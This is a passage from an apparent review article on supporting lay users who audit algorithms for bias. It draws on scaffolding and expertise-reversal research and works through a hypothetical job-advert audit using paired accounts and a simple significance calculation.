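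Other features of the study limit what we can conclude from it about beginners. Students had either all three aids or none, so we cannot separate the effects of each. They had only twelve minutes, which left little time to use up the suggestions and return to their own ideas. They also succeeded by provoking a single bad reply, which does not require the comparison that an auditor needs to show a pattern.

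Experienced people seem to treat suggestions more freely. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied 11 industry practitioners who used a tool that rewrites test prompts from an invented person's viewpoint and suggests further changes. All 11 edited prompts in response to the suggestions. Several used suggestions to come up with ideas of their own, and one said, "I don't have to follow them strictly".

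Practitioners who made more edits to the rewritten prompts tended to have more successful attacks (*r* = .79), while those who created more fictional people tended to have fewer (*r* = −.68). Reworking a suggestion may be more productive than asking for another. However, the researchers recruited these 11 people through their own contacts, and everyone used the tool after two other methods. The contrast with the HAAC students is also imperfect, because the practitioners edited test prompts and the students accepted finished reports.

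In the Vipera study, Huang and colleagues found no significant difference between students and experts in where they got their ideas. The study had only four experts, so it could have detected only a very large difference.

The timing of AI help may matter for beginners. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports an experiment in which novices inspected software requirements for signs of poor writing. Help from a language model made them less accurate at detecting problems and did not significantly change how long they took. Those who had the help from the start also learned less. Checking a document for known faults is a narrower task than auditing, but the result suggests that beginners who start with AI help may be slower to develop the skill they need to question it.

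The HAAC study could help answer this question because about half of the students had the aids first. If those students later did better without help than the students who started unaided, the suggestions probably taught them something that lasted at least a few minutes. If they did worse, they may have come to depend on the aids. Park and colleagues have not published that comparison.

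## What support users need at different levels of literacy

One student in the HAAC study found suggestions very helpful when they had no ideas, but much less so once they had one. Wu and Xian expect users' needs to also vary with their knowledge of algorithms. They point out that in many user audits the users had some expertise, while people with little or none needed support from researchers or more technical peers. They want tools to offer knowledge and prompts suited to different levels of literacy, but the tools tried so far give every user much the same help.

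Research on learning suggests two reasons to vary it. People outgrow help, and help that they have outgrown can get in their way.

### Support that fades

The psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the idea of scaffolding in 1976, in a study of how a tutor helped 30 children aged three to five build a pyramid from 21 blocks. The tutor let the children work out as much as they could, began with spoken help, and stepped in only when necessary. *The Metaphor of Scaffolding* (Stone, 1998) lists the six kinds of help that Wood, Bruner and Ross identified: getting the child interested, narrowing the choices, keeping the goal in view, pointing out what matters, controlling frustration, and demonstrating a solution.

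Auditing tools offer several of these kinds of support. MapMyFeed would remind users of their goal, Vipera points out features of a picture, and WeAudit shows worked examples. Their designers have paid less attention to frustration, although about half of the students who tried HAAC found nothing in either round.

Wood, Bruner and Ross also argued that "comprehension of the solution must precede production", so a child has to recognise a good solution before producing one. The children knew they were building a tower, but someone who has never seen an audit goal doesn't know what one looks like. That is a reason to show them a finished goal before asking them to write their own, even though the example may anchor them.

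Scaffolding differs from other help because the helper takes it away. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, argues that this withdrawal, called fading, is part of what defines scaffolding, and that the helper must keep checking what the learner can do alone. If the support never fades, Pea calls the arrangement "distributed intelligence", in which the person and the tool do the task together and nobody expects the person to manage without it.

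Some auditing aids do not need to fade. IndieLabel predicts a user's ratings of thousands of comments, which the user could not rate by hand in half an hour, even with practice. But users can learn to ask, without a prompt, who is harmed or what else differs between two accounts. If such prompts never fade, users may keep filling in boxes without understanding what they are for. Pea similarly worries that templates in software for science lessons may leave students "parroting" scientific forms of thinking.

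Experiments with children support adjusting help to the learner. In 1978, Wood and two colleagues taught 32 three-year-olds to solve a block puzzle, using one of four teaching methods with each child. For one group of eight, the adult used five increasingly explicit levels of help, moving up or down a level after each piece depending on how the child had done. These children later did better on their own than the other groups, though Stone points out that nobody had tested the children beforehand. In 1993, Day and Cordon compared adjusted and unadjusted help for 64 third-grade pupils working on a balance-scale task. The pupils with adjusted help learned faster and retained more, even after the researchers accounted for verbal intelligence, impulsivity and independence.

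In these experiments, the adult knew the right answer and could see immediately whether the child had found it. An auditing tool has no right answer to check the user's work against, so it is harder to tell when to withdraw help.

### Support that gets in the way

The expertise reversal effect occurs when a teaching method that works better than another for novices works worse for people who know more about the task. Yeung and colleagues demonstrated it in 1998 with a reading exercise. Some readers saw definitions of unfamiliar words above those words, while others looked them up in a glossary at the end. Fifth-grade pupils understood the text better with the definitions above the words, but university students did better with the glossary. Children and university students differ in more than knowledge, but the researchers found the same reversal between two groups of eighth-grade pupils,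 one from remedial English classes and one with more knowledge.

The usual explanation is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Novices use guidance in place of knowledge they lack, but people who already have the knowledge must still read the guidance and reconcile it with what they know, which takes attention away from the task. The effect is strongest when they can't ignore the guidance.

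The reversal does not always appear. When Tuovinen and Sweller taught people to use a database program in 1999, worked examples helped novices but made no difference to those who knew more. In a 2003 study of science learning, Seufert found that the students with the least knowledge could not use the help because they lacked the basic concepts of the subject, while students with a little more knowledge benefited.

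Nobody has tested either idea directly in auditing. Testing fading would require gradually withdrawing a tool's prompts and checking whether users still set good goals. Testing for a reversal would require giving the same aid to people whose knowledge had been measured. Only a few studies come close. Morales-Navarro and colleagues gave experienced teenagers less instruction but had no fully instructed group for comparison, and the Vipera study had too few experts to show a reversal. Park and colleagues held 15 consultations with three industry practitioners to decide which auditing tasks AI should automate, assist with or leave to people, but they gave every auditor the same arrangement.

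Zhao and colleagues note that much of the research on supporting particular groups of user auditors concerns young people. The researchers in those studies tailor help to age, which is a poor indicator of what someone knows about algorithms.

### One complaint at three levels

Suppose Ana borrows her brother's phone, looks at a job site they both use, and says, "I am shown worse job adverts than my brother." The help she needs depends on how she explains the difference.

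| | Unaware that an algorithm selects the adverts | Has a folk theory | Knows roughly how the system works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's explanation | "He must have looked on a better day." | "The site hides good jobs from women." | "It could be my gender, my past clicks or the employers' choices." |
| Missing from the goal | The system and its behaviour | A fair comparison | The amount of evidence and the result that would count |
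| Most useful aid | A short explanation, with both sets of adverts side by side | Rival explanations, with a way to check each | Sampling advice |
| Support for the aid | Inference | Some evidence from groups, none from individuals | Some evidence from teenagers, with other help mixed in |

**Unaware users.** Gagrčin and colleagues report that awareness of algorithms varies between platforms, so a person may know that a video app chooses videos for them and still assume that everyone sees the same job adverts. At this level, Ana knows who may be harmed and has someone to compare herself with, but she does not know there is a system to audit. A list of rival explanations would probably mean as little to her as the help did to Seufert's least knowledgeable students.

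She first needs to learn that the site chooses adverts for each visitor, based on what they say about themselves, what they click on, and whom the employers want to reach. Seeing both sets of adverts side by side would let her apply this. No auditing study has tried such an explanation on people who did not know an algorithm was involved. Solyst and colleagues gave a lesson about bias instead.

**Users with a folk theory.** Ana can now name a system, a behaviour and an affected group. Telling her that an algorithm chooses the adverts adds nothing, and she may take it as proof that she was right. She needs a reason to doubt that comparing her adverts with her brother's isolates the effect of gender. He may also be four years older, live in another city and have spent the past month searching for engineering jobs.

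A tool could list these differences and suggest a check for each, such as setting both accounts to the same city or typing the same searches. The aim would be to test her theory rather than talk her out of it, since it may be correct. In DeVos and colleagues' workshops, questions on a report form helped groups spot missing information, but those groups were judging a stranger's report. Someone working alone may be less willing to look for flaws in their own theory.

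**Users who know roughly how the system works.** Ana realises that two phones prove little and that she needs pairs of accounts that differ only in gender. She may not know how many pairs to create or what result should convince her. She would benefit from advice to decide both before looking at any adverts, and to count each pair once, however many adverts it produces. If she counted each advert separately, she would be treating related results as separate evidence, the error that Ibrahim and Girmay demonstrated with TikTok view counts.

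A study in which Morales-Navarro and colleagues asked teenagers to test more pictures gives some evidence that this kind of advice helps, though the teenagers also had other help. The expertise reversal effect suggests that the tool should now leave out the explanation of how adverts reach users, but this is an inference from research in other subjects.

### Ten pairs of accounts

Ana can now turn her complaint into a testable question: does this site show better-paid jobs to people who say they are men? She opens 20 new accounts in ten pairs. Both accounts in a pair have the same age, city, qualifications and work history, and a first name that suits either gender. She runs the same searches on both at the same times. The two accounts differ only in stated gender, and she tosses a coin for each pair to decide which is the man's.

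After a week, she takes the first 50 adverts with a stated salary from each account and finds the median salary for each account. A pair favours the brother if the man's account has the higher median, and a tie counts against her theory.

If stated gender makes no difference and there are no ties, each pair is equally likely to favour either account. The probability that at least *k* of the ten pairs favour the brother is

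P(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ C(10, *i*) / 2<sup>10</sup>, summed from *i* = *k* to 10,

where C(10, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* pairs out of ten. For at least eight pairs this is (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024, or 5.5%. For at least nine it is 11 / 1,024, or about 1.1%. Researchers commonly want a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, so eight pairs narrowly miss and nine pass. Ana should therefore choose nine as her pass mark before she starts. If she would also treat a result in favour of women as evidence of bias, both probabilities double, to about 10.9% and 2.1%.

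Suppose nine pairs favour the brother. A site that ignored stated gender would produce a result at least this lopsided 1.1% of the time, so this is good evidence that stated gender affected which adverts the site showed to people with these profiles that week. It does not mean there is a 98.9% probability that the site discriminates.

The result also doesn't show who is responsible. The site's algorithm may favour men, several employers may have asked to reach them, or one large advertising campaign may account for all nine pairs. Counting pairs doesn't measure the size of the pay gap, so Ana should report the salaries as well. She still can't say that gender explains the difference between her adverts and her brother's, because the siblings differ in other ways.

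A lower score would not show that the site is unbiased. If the site favoured the man's account in 70% of pairs, Ana would reach nine out of ten only about 15% of the time, so she would usually miss the bias. With 30 pairs, she could set the threshold at 20, which an unbiased site would reach by chance 4.9% of the time. She would then detect the same 70% bias about 73% of the time.

The accounts also behave identically, so the test will not show whether the site responds to any differences in which jobs real men and women click on. The test is also a lot of work for one person, and many platforms forbid fake accounts, so Ana may need help from researchers or from other users who want to test the same thing.

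### Judging what a user knows

Someone who arrives with a complaint may leave if the tool starts with a knowledge test. Asking people to rate their own literacy is quicker, but self-ratings are almost unrelated to test scores. A tool could let users choose their own help, but Pea doubts that people who do not know how to structure an inquiry can choose well, and says they would need "scaffolds for the scaffolds". Studies of courses that let learners control their own instruction have found worse learning more often than better learning.

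Education researchers have developed faster tests of what learners know. In one, learners see a problem briefly and give only their first step towards solving it. People who know the subject tend to skip the early steps and give a more advanced one. In algebra, geometry and arithmetic word problems, scores on these tests correlated with traditional measures at up to .92, and the tests took as little as a fifth of the time.

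An auditing tool could ask, "What would you check first?" If Ana were unaware of the algorithm, she might say she would look again tomorrow. With a folk theory, she might look for more bad adverts in her own account, and with more knowledge she might open a second account. Another version of the test shows people a possible step and asks whether it is correct, which might suit users who find an open question difficult. For example, the tool could ask Ana whether looking at her brother's phone again would settle the matter. In physics and mathematics, scores on this version correlated at .71 and .75 with ratings of how the same students solved problems. But those subjects have agreed solutions, so researchers would have to check whether answers to the auditing questions predict the quality of users' audit goals.

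A tool could also adapt to how people use it. Huang and colleagues suggest that future versions of Vipera could track whether users keep adding features to one branch of the scene graph or move between branches. The software could then offer a "focus" mode to the first group and a "discover" mode to the second. They have not tested this, and it would identify how users work rather than how much they know. An auditor who stays in one branch may have found something important or may not know where else to look.

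The goal may be easier to judge than the person. If Ana names a system and a group in her draft but no pass mark, the tool can offer help with the pass mark, whatever else she knows. It could start with a question, give an example if her answer is vague, and offer less help next time if she manages alone, much as Wood and colleagues did with the blocks. This approach would also suit people who know one platform well and another badly. However, it can miss confident mistakes, because a wrong answer fills a box just as well as a good one. The tool also shouldn't treat an audit that finds no bias as a sign that the user needs more help, because the system may be fair.

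The benefits of good adaptation may be easy to miss. Sibley and Fabian compared teaching that used technology to adapt to students with ordinary teaching. Students taught adaptively did better on delayed measures of learning but not on immediate ones, and the effect varied with the subject and the level of adaptive elements. An auditing study that examined only the goals people set while using the tool could therefore miss a later improvement.

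Misjudging a user's level of algorithm literacy will do less harm if the user can close explanations they don't need and ask for others.

### Technical novices who know the harm

Chartered College's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* defines "expertise" as narrow, task-specific knowledge rather than high-level professional expertise. By this definition, Ana can be a novice at sampling and an expert on bad jobs.

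Suppose Ana is a home carer. She knows that an advert with a high hourly rate can be a poor offer if the employer does not pay for travel between clients or guarantee any hours. The median salary in her test is easy to calculate, but it would make such adverts look good. She could instead write down what makes an advert worse for a carer, then rate the adverts without knowing which account received them, so that her theory cannot influence her ratings.

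Ana probably already knows most of what a long introduction to unfair working conditions would cover, and its examples might distract her from her own. She may still need a prompt to use what she knows, as most users did in the study that preceded WeAudit. A question such as "What would make one of these jobs worse for you?" could prompt her without suggesting an answer.

However, a tool should not infer from a person's job or identity that they have this knowledge, as the differences among the educators in Hawai'i show. A carer who has always worked in one building may never have thought about unpaid travel. A software engineer auditing the same site might skip the sampling advice but need a home carer to explain why the job advertised with the highest pay could be the worst one.
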